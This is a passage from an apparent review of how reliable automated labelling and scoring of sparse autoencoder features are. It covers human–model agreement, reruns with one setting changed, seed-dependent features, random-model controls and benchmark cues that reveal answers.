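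This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that the input and output differ in meaning for 70.7 per cent of features with two good labels. If the two people disagreed mainly about where "same meaning" ends and "shift" begins, that percentage depends heavily on who judges the features. Agreement was also lower on one kind of judgement in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), where the kappa between people and model judges was 0.75 for the quality of descriptions but 0.48 for the soundness of plans to test them.

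DeepSeek's ratings of the link had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of the two people, not far below the 0.87 between the two people. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same kind of evidence for all 250 features, its correlation with DeepSeek was only 0.65. The 40 features covered the whole range of ratings by design, but most of the 250 had already passed, so their ratings were bunched together, as in Jin and colleagues' study. A narrow range can lower a correlation, so these figures do not necessarily show that DeepSeek rates more like people than like another model.

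A more basic limit, which also applies to Tjuatja and Neubig's review of Claude's labels, is that people saw the agent's labels before forming their own opinion. Someone who first reads "tourism leads to destinations" may not notice a different pattern. *Many Are My Names* (2026) has the same limit. A model judge described the effect of amplifying a feature and listed which outputs showed it. Two annotators read the description, but not the list, and decided which outputs showed the effect. They agreed with each other on 93 per cent of outputs (kappa 0.85), and the judge agreed with the first annotator on 92 per cent. This is good evidence that the judge applies its own description consistently, but much weaker evidence that the description was right, since both annotators started from it.

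### When the model scores higher than people

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared a pipeline with people on two features of an image model, one for tree branches and one for water. Each image was a bird photograph divided into a grid of 16 patches. People saw five images with the feature's activity in each patch marked as low, medium or high, wrote down what the feature responded to, and then predicted its activity in ten new images. The pipeline did the same from written captions of the patches, with Google's Gemma as both explainer and scorer.

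The correlation between predicted and actual activity was higher for Gemma on both features:

| Feature | Gemma | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The pipeline's advantage probably did not come from better labels. Most people correctly named branches and water, and the team had already removed five of the 21 participants because their answers were missing or too vague. Predicting activity was the tedious part, because each person had to rate 320 patches. The survey took 25 minutes on average, which leaves less than five seconds per patch.

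The table also compares the model with a typical person, not with the group. Averaging many people's answers cancels some of their individual mistakes. If the average person's predictions correlate at r with the truth, and different people's predictions correlate at ρ with each other, the average prediction of k people should reach about

r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

With 16 people and ρ = 0.5, that would be 0.70 for branches and 0.86 for water, about as good as Gemma. The actual ρ may differ, but the comparison does not show that the model beats a panel of people.

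It also does not show that people and the model find the same images difficult. The correlation between their scores over 14 images was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The team analysed six other images separately because the feature was inactive in every patch. Gemma recognised four of these six, and seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them.

### From matching people to replacing them

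If a model matches people on a few dozen features, that does not show it can replace them on the rest, because the samples are too small to rule out rare but systematic failures. If a model misjudges a type of feature that makes up 5 per cent of an SAE, a random sample of 30 features has about a one in five chance of containing none of that type, and a sample of 40 has about a one in eight chance. In an SAE with 100,000 features, the model would misjudge 5,000.

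The features in these samples also tend to be easy. Chiaburu and colleagues picked two of the most active features, both with obvious subjects, and Jin and colleagues' scorer was right on over 90% of texts. Agreement was much lower in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where three psychologists and the model Qwen3-235B separately judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists answered individually, then discussed their disagreements to reach a joint verdict.

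| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen kept | 103 | 183 |
| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model kept three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but it kept twice as many features as they did, and they rejected nearly two thirds of its choices. Overall agreement was 70 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.31. Passing one labelling task therefore does not guarantee that a model will pass another, although the question was different from Jin and colleagues', so the difficulty of the features may not explain the whole difference in results.

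Features that neither people nor the model understand can also raise the correlation between their scores. On one in seven features, Paulo and Belrose found the intruder less than 30 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing. If the model is guessing on these features too, its scores will be similar to theirs. There may be more such features than the scores suggest, because a person who guesses on all 15 prompts still has a 16 per cent chance of scoring above 30 per cent. A pipeline that must label every feature will label these too, and its scorer's agreement with people is no reason to believe those labels.

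### Dividing the work

The case for using models is strongest for predicting activity from a label. The work is repetitive, models seem to do it about as well as individual people, and the predictions can be checked against the network's recorded activations. People are more useful where there is no such record, as when someone must decide whether two meanings are the same or whether a label is too vague to use. Even then, two people should first try the categories on the same features, as Liu and colleagues did, and rewrite the definitions if one of them uses a category much more than the other.

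In the final workflow of *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, a psychologist audits the model's labels, and three psychologists settle the uncertain cases. This saves expert time, but an audit limited to the features the model kept would miss the 35 valid ones it rejected. These made up 8 per cent of its rejections, so a random sample of 100 rejected features should include about eight valid ones. For at least a random sample of features, the auditor should also write a label from the examples before reading the model's, and be free to answer that there is no pattern.

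## Experiments that rerun the pipeline with one setting changed

Two annotators can disagree about a feature simply because the pipeline showed them different texts. Researchers can measure how much such choices matter by rerunning the pipeline and changing one setting at a time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* did this for four common scores.

### Five experiments on two models

The team worked with Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model about 50 times as large, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. In the basic setup, Gemini Flash wrote a label from the ten texts that activated a feature most strongly. It then scored the label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment varied one part of this setup:

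- *Corpus*: the Pile, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub
- *Draw*: five random sets of ten texts, each from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly
- *Explainer*: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- *Wording*: the original label or one of three paraphrases
- *Architecture*: a standard ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE (which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch) or a Matryoshka SAE (which nests smaller SAEs inside larger ones)

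Researchers usually want scores to show differences between architectures. Ideally, the draw, explainer and wording would not affect the scores, because they are not properties of the feature.

### Which scores hold up

The table gives the ICC, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features.

| Setting changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
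|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

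Paraphrasing the label made little difference except in fuzzing, where the ICC was about 0.25. But fuzzing scores mostly averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Language models reached 0.838 on the fuzzing runs that Chen examined, so the poor reliability may be specific to this version of the test.

New draws reduced consistency the most. A feature's simulation or purity score in one draw did not predict its score in another. For one Pythia feature, Gemini Flash wrote nearly the same label about algebraic equations and variable assignments in all five draws. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, the team attributes the difference to the texts used for scoring.

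Labels can also change while the score stays fairly stable. The labels for one Apertus feature described headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. The team lists this feature as an example of stability, but a reader wouldn't guess from the four labels that they belong to the same feature. The average embedding similarity between the labels was 0.84, so a figure that high is no evidence that labels agree. Researchers need to check the stability of labels and scores separately.

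The ICC of 0.85 for detection across explainers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both explainers saw the same ten texts. If those texts happened to make a feature easy to label, both labels would score well, and that luck would raise the ICC as if it were a lasting difference between features. With new draws of texts, the ICC on Apertus fell to 0.07.

On Apertus, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 in both the explainer and the draw experiments, but the ICC was high in one and close to zero in the other. A lack of variation in feature quality therefore can't by itself explain why one ICC was so low.

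### Dividing up the variance

To compare the settings on one scale, the team used variance decomposition, which treats each score as a sum of separate contributions:

score = μ + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + wording + architecture

Here μ is the overall average, and each of the other terms varies around zero. A setting's share is the variance of its term divided by the total variance. For example, suppose changing the draw typically moves scores by 0.20 and changing the architecture typically moves them by 0.05. The variances are 0.04 and 0.0025, so the draw's share is 16 times the architecture's, although its effect on the score is only four times as large.

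The team's estimates, in per cent, were:

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
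| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes 59 per cent of the simulation variance on Pythia to draws, and no more than 11 per cent of the variance in any setting to architecture. In both sets of figures, the four pipeline choices together account for far more variance than architecture does.

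However, that comparison sets four choices against one. For detection on Apertus, architecture has a larger share than either explainer or wording. The shares also depend on which options the team picked. Source code is very different from web pages, so comparing only the Pile and C4 would probably have reduced the corpus's share. Each row adds up to about 100 per cent without the feature term, so the table does not show how much of the variation in scores comes from the features.

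The results are a bigger problem for comparisons between papers than within one, because if a team runs two SAEs through the same pipeline, anything that raises or lowers both sets of scores equally cancels out. Even so, no architecture was consistently best. Matryoshka features had the lowest average simulation score on Pythia (0.60, against 0.76 for the standard SAE) and the highest on Apertus (0.68, against 0.64).

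The detection scores on Apertus show how easily an unnoticed setting could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. BatchTopK features averaged 0.70 in the architecture experiment, and the other two designs averaged 0.62. But in the explainer experiment, BatchTopK features also averaged 0.62, even though the corpus, explainer and scorer were the same. Each BatchTopK average covers about 250 features, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.08 between them.

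### Stable averages, unstable rankings

Average scores can stay the same while the ranking of individual features changes. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.18. Anyone who picks the best features for closer study could therefore pick different ones on another draw.

To measure how far such selections overlap, the team took the k highest-scoring features from each of two runs and calculated the Jaccard index:

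J = features on both lists / features on at least one list

If a run scores N features, two random lists have an index of about k/(2N − k). Dividing the observed index by this value gives the lift, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

Suppose two runs score 250 features and their top-ten lists share two. The lists contain 18 different features, so J is 2/18 = 0.111. The value expected by chance is 10/490 = 0.020, so the lift is about 5.4, even though eight of the ten features on each list are missing from the other.

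For simulation, the top-ten lift across draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, which is no better than chance. For detection on Pythia, it was 2.1, or less than one shared feature per pair of lists. Ties probably contribute to this low overlap. Detection used 20 texts per feature, so scores move in steps of 0.05, which is about one standard deviation. Many features must have tied, so the top-ten list depends on how the software breaks ties.

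The average simulation and purity scores were not stable across draws at all:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The averages changed a lot between draws, and almost identically in two unrelated models, so something must have affected every feature in a draw at once. If the software had picked texts independently for each feature, chance differences would mostly have cancelled out, and the averages would have differed by a few hundredths. The software may have reused the same random seed for every feature, and so taken texts from the same positions in each list of 100.

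These shared shifts make the effect of sampling look worse than it is for some purposes, because they would cancel if two SAEs were compared on the same draw. They also lower the ICC. Shifts of this size would have limited the ICC for simulation to about 0.56 even if every Pythia feature had kept its rank. But they do not fully explain the effect of sampling, because a shift that affects all features equally would leave the top-ten lists unchanged.

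### What the corpus results can show

A feature may really do different things in different kinds of text, so a low ICC across corpora doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are unreliable. For example, one Pythia feature got a label about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub. The team accepts this point but replies that reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both fairly general. That reply is weaker than it seems, because a new corpus also brings new examples. If scores depend on which examples are drawn, they will differ between corpora even when the feature behaves the same in both.

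The study also covers only one layer per model and uses only Gemini Flash as the scorer. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases too, and might be especially likely to treat them as equivalent. When the team repeated the test with paraphrases from GPT-4o mini, the ICC stayed high for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity. None of these tests would reveal a cue that is present in every setting.

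### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

The team proposes a Stability Check for researchers to run before they interpret a difference in scores. It repeats the evaluation several times with one factor changed, preferably the draw, and sets minimums of 0.5 for the ICC and 2 for the top-k lift. None of the four scores passes on either model when the draw changes. When only the wording changes, all but fuzzing pass. Five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 language-model calls and six hours, so the check is feasible for a small study.

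The lift threshold is too easy to meet. With 250 features, a single feature shared between two top-ten lists gives a lift of 2.6, and two random lists share at least one feature about a third of the time. Averaging over the ten pairs of lists from five draws makes passing by chance less likely, but two explainers give only one pair. For detection on Pythia, the lift between the explainers was 2.56, or one shared feature out of ten. Reporting the number of shared features next to the lift would show how small the overlap is.

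The team's Minimum Reporting Checklist covers the corpus, sampling, draws, explainer and stability. A paper that uses only one draw should acknowledge this as a limitation. The checklist does not include random seeds, but the shifts between draws are a good reason to report the seeds and whether every feature used the same one.

### When the feature does not come back

The reruns so far label features from an already trained SAE. A stricter test is to retrain the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order. The only difference was the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from.

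An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature with one in the other SAE to make the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They matched the features twice, once by the directions the SAE uses to detect them (the encoder) and once by the directions it uses to rebuild the activations (the decoder). A feature counted as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

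By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

A feature that doesn't reappear can still have a high-scoring label. One feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was almost unrelated, and its label described characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the scores were so different. On average, features that appeared in more SAEs had better labels, but many that appeared in only one also had labels that scored well.

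### How much depends on the SAE

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active at each token (here 64). About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Standard ReLU SAEs were more stable, and less than 1 per cent of their features reappeared that rarely, but they reproduced the model's activations less accurately.

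More training data makes features more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Autointerpretability scores did not rise as steadily. For one ReLU SAE, the average was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million, so someone looking only at the scores would have seen almost no sign that the features were still changing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

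Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They matched features one to one and found an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is compatible with the lower figures, because the average can be high even if some features have no good match. For example, it would also be about 0.80 if 70 per cent of features matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40. They also found that closer matches tend to have more similar labels, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse labels from an earlier SAE.

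Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to reappear, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe every point on a flat surface, so two SAEs may cover the same surface with different pairs of directions. The team tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Features that shared a two-dimensional surface reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

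Unstable features also tend to get different kinds of labels from stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable features. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with an accuracy of 0.88. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore a reason to check whether the feature reappears.

### What a reproducible label means without its feature

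If a team publishes its SAE's weights, others can rerun the labelling on the same features. The Supreme Court feature could get the same label every time, and that label would correctly describe what the feature responds to. But the claim that the language model has a feature for Supreme Court citations is harder to defend, because another SAE trained on the same data may divide up the activations differently.

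For a claim about the model, the feature and its label both have to come back:

P(label reproduces) = P(feature reappears) × P(label matches, given that the feature reappears)

If 42 per cent of features reappear and 90 per cent of those get an equivalent label, only about 38 per cent of the labels reproduce. Better explainers can raise the share of equivalent labels, but not the share of features that reappear. If one SAE has no feature for a concept, that is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another seed might have produced one.

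To test the whole process, a team would train at least two SAEs, match their features, label each set separately and compare the labels. The match has to be close. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, both matchings paired two features with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but one feature's label was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

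Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, but it may be possible to identify the doubtful features with less. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted from a single SAE which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranks the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although the team had expected isolated features to be more stable.

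The 87 per cent figure is for clear cases, because the team left out features that reappeared with some seeds but not others. When Lim and colleagues applied a version of the method trained on Pythia-70M to GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled its inputs to suit GPT-2, which raised the figure to 77 per cent. Training a second SAE is still the more direct test for labels that support an important claim.

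## Control tests with random models, shuffled labels and rules that never read the label

A control test replaces something the score should depend on with something meaningless to see whether the score falls. It can expose a flaw that reruns with different settings miss because every setting shares it. Suppose the label "Arabic script" scores 0.90 for its feature, and a label written for an unrelated feature scores 0.88 on the same snippets. The 0.90 is then poor evidence that the feature has anything to do with Arabic.

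| What the researcher replaces | Replacement | What a score that stays high would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The label | A label from another feature | The scorer's answers hardly depend on the label |
| The scorer | A simple rule that cannot see the label | The test items give away the answers |
| The model | A model with random weights | The score does not depend on what the model learned |
| The SAE's directions | Random directions | The score does not depend on the directions the SAE learned |

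### Labelling a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) left in place
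- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs

The noise version is there to show what a failing score looks like. It has no consistent representation of any word, so there should be nothing to label.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features and scored them by fuzzing. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change these results.

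A random model can have features that are easy to label because the same word always enters it as the same numbers. Suppose the activations are **x** = D**z** + noise, where only a few of the many entries in **z** are active and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z** + noise. This changes the directions but not which entries are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with artificial data, that random layers may also make activations sparser than the input. They leave open which effect matters more.

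Many features of the random models seem to respond to single words. In the untrained version of the largest model, the strongest examples for one feature are all of the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or Asics shoes. In a fully randomised version, another feature activates on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens:

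H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using logarithms to base 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise. The largest trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they fired on many different words and their labels still predicted when.

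Critics responded by blaming the scoring method. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that "activates on this token" is the easiest label for a language model to write and test. Another would bet strongly that features from random models are much worse than those from trained ones. The thread also cites a 2023 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues found many single-word features in a random one-layer model and could not make sense of most of the others.

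The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. A label such as "the word *papers*" can be correct for a feature in a random model. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that a well-labelled feature must reflect something the model learned, but not the claim that a label describes when its feature fires. Joshi and colleagues cite the result as an example of what can happen when researchers don't specify exactly what a metric is supposed to estimate.

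### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They tried three versions:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the directions that rebuild the activations stay at their random starting values.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: these directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
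- *Frozen Encoder*: the directions that detect each feature stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold for firing.

The main tests used SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and tried to tell 50 active text sequences from 50 inactive ones. For the BatchTopK design, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

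The team also compared the SAEs on tests that don't involve labels. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, with a score of 0.5 for guessing. The editing test checks whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

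| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is too strong. Training usually helps, but often by surprisingly little. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The labelling test had only one run. For their headline figures, they chose the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different SAEs.

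Which part of the SAE is random matters for labels, because a label describes when a feature fires and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so their features unsurprisingly fire on recognisable kinds of text. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant control, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. The label score therefore depends on whether the encoder has learned anything.

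The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point **r** can be written as 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction worth learning, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point practically never has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given target, but this does not rule out a partial match.

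Partial learning is probably not the whole explanation. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the largest possible cosine with **u** to 0.31, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design. Each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. A labelling study that can train only one should choose the Frozen Encoder.

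### How test items give away the answer

Controls with random models and features test what a high score means when the scorer works as intended. Chen asks whether a high score requires the label at all. Several rules in the study rely only on how the software built the test items. One of them, the mark-counting rule, has a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs.

The mark counts differ because of a small inconsistency in the code. Each run has about 20 active snippets and five inactive ones. In an active snippet, the software marks tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the snippet. Inactive snippets have no such tokens, so in each one it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the active snippets, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 0.3 threshold, so a snippet with activations of 10, 2 and 1 gets one mark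 but counts as three active tokens. In one run for a GPT-2 feature, every active snippet has one mark and every inactive snippet has two, so counting marks is enough to classify all 25 snippets correctly.

Chen proves a limit on how well any rule that uses only the marks can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between active and inactive snippets in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. If 90 per cent of active snippets have one mark, 10 per cent have two, and all inactive snippets have two, TV is 0.9 and the best rule scores 0.95. If each mark pattern is equally common in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

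The rule that scored 0.969 uses the value of n, which Chen supplies, so Chen also tried rules that use only the unlabelled marks in a run. One predicts "active" if a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run. It scored 0.905, but Chen had found it after seeing the data. Another rule from the same search scored 0.173, so the result depends heavily on which rule is chosen. Chen then fixed the successful rule in advance and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.837 against 0.794, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

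A token's position can also reveal the answer. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91 per cent of active snippets peak on the ninth token. In a simulation test, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others, whatever the feature responds to, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In the fuzzing runs, a rule that answers "active" if the middle token is marked scores 0.979. This score is partly an accident of how the software resets its random seed, which makes the marks on inactive snippets almost always miss the middle token. With randomly placed marks, the rule would average 0.880.

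The current version of delphi no longer centres snippets by default, but a different cue now helps distinguish active from inactive snippets. Delphi always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in an inactive snippet, but marks that token in only 4 per cent of active ones. A rule that answers "active" whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that snippets are centred only when the setting `center_examples` is off, so a paper that reported the setting correctly could still mislead readers about what the scorer saw.

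The third cue affects OpenAI's simulation scores, which mix the sequences that activate a neuron most with random ones. A prediction can do well by getting each sequence's overall level right, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen separates the two contributions:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

- r_w is the correlation within sequences, after subtracting each sequence's average.
- r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted averages.
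- η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

Someone who knew only the true average of each sequence would score η. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels. Even predicting 1 for the first five sequences in the file and 0 for the rest scores 0.227, because OpenAI's files list the most active sequences first. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used this rule. Credit for sequence averages is also partly deserved, since a label about cooking should help find texts about cooking, but the combined score does not show how much of the credit is for sequence averages.

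### A rule for reporting scores

Chen proposes that papers report each score next to the best score from a set of label-free rules, chosen in advance and run on the same items. If S is that best score, a result counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > S and score with a shuffled label ≤ S

Neuronpedia's GPT-2 fuzzing runs fail the first condition, although the scorers could have scored 0.838 entirely by reading good labels. Passing is not conclusive either, because a researcher may not think of the rule that exploits a cue.

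Chen also recommends four checks for benchmarks:

1. Report the best label-free rule beside every score.
2. Cut snippets at random distances from the peak, and include the start marker when recording activations.
3. Give inactive snippets marks that follow the same pattern as those in active ones.
4. For simulation, report the within-sequence part of the score.

When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's snippets, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the start marker included and 0.08 without it.

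### Whether the cues changed the conclusions

A cue can be present without any scorer using it, and Chen found little evidence that language models count marks. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about as likely to accept an active snippet when its number of marks was typical of inactive snippets as when it was not. The position of the marks may have mattered more, since Gemini accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Those snippets may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by only 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

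Chen tested this more directly by removing the cues. In the rebuilt items, each inactive snippet had marks copied from an active one, and both rules' scores fell to about 0.5. Llama's score changed by −0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Google has shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028, though a quarter of its replies were in a format the software couldn't read.

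Heap and colleagues' noise version also suggests that Llama was not relying on mark cues. Their fuzzing items came from delphi too, so the noise version probably contained similar cues. If Llama had been relying on them, it should have scored well above chance there, and it did not.

Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 when trained with labels and 0.438, or 83 per cent as much, when trained without them. A team that trains its own scorer on such data should therefore take more care than one using a general-purpose model.

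Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong. For one pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, earlier work had reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the larger SAE. When Chen reran the comparison with Llama, removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. Both before and after the removal, the gap had the opposite sign from the published one and could be due to chance. The cues therefore don't explain the published ordering, but the rerun didn't confirm it either.

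To test rankings of individual features, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen compared Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on "natural windows", 64-token stretches of web text with the peak at a random position. The rank correlation over 49 features was 0.73, and a test planned in advance found no harm to the ranking. That test may not be very sensitive, because it also found no harm in any of 200 trials in which Chen planted a position cue for half of the features. However, the planted cue raised scores without changing their order much, so there may have been no harm to detect.

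The natural windows also provide the best evidence that labels matter. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The best position rule scored only 0.015. Jev meets both of Chen's conditions against position rules, but it barely meets the second, so in practice the comparison needs some allowance for chance.

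Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's snippets, at 0.478. When Chen varied snippet length and the centring of peaks separately, shorter snippets raised the score by 0.084 and centring lowered it by 0.006, so the cue from centred peaks does not explain the higher score.

### Rebuilding marks that nobody stored

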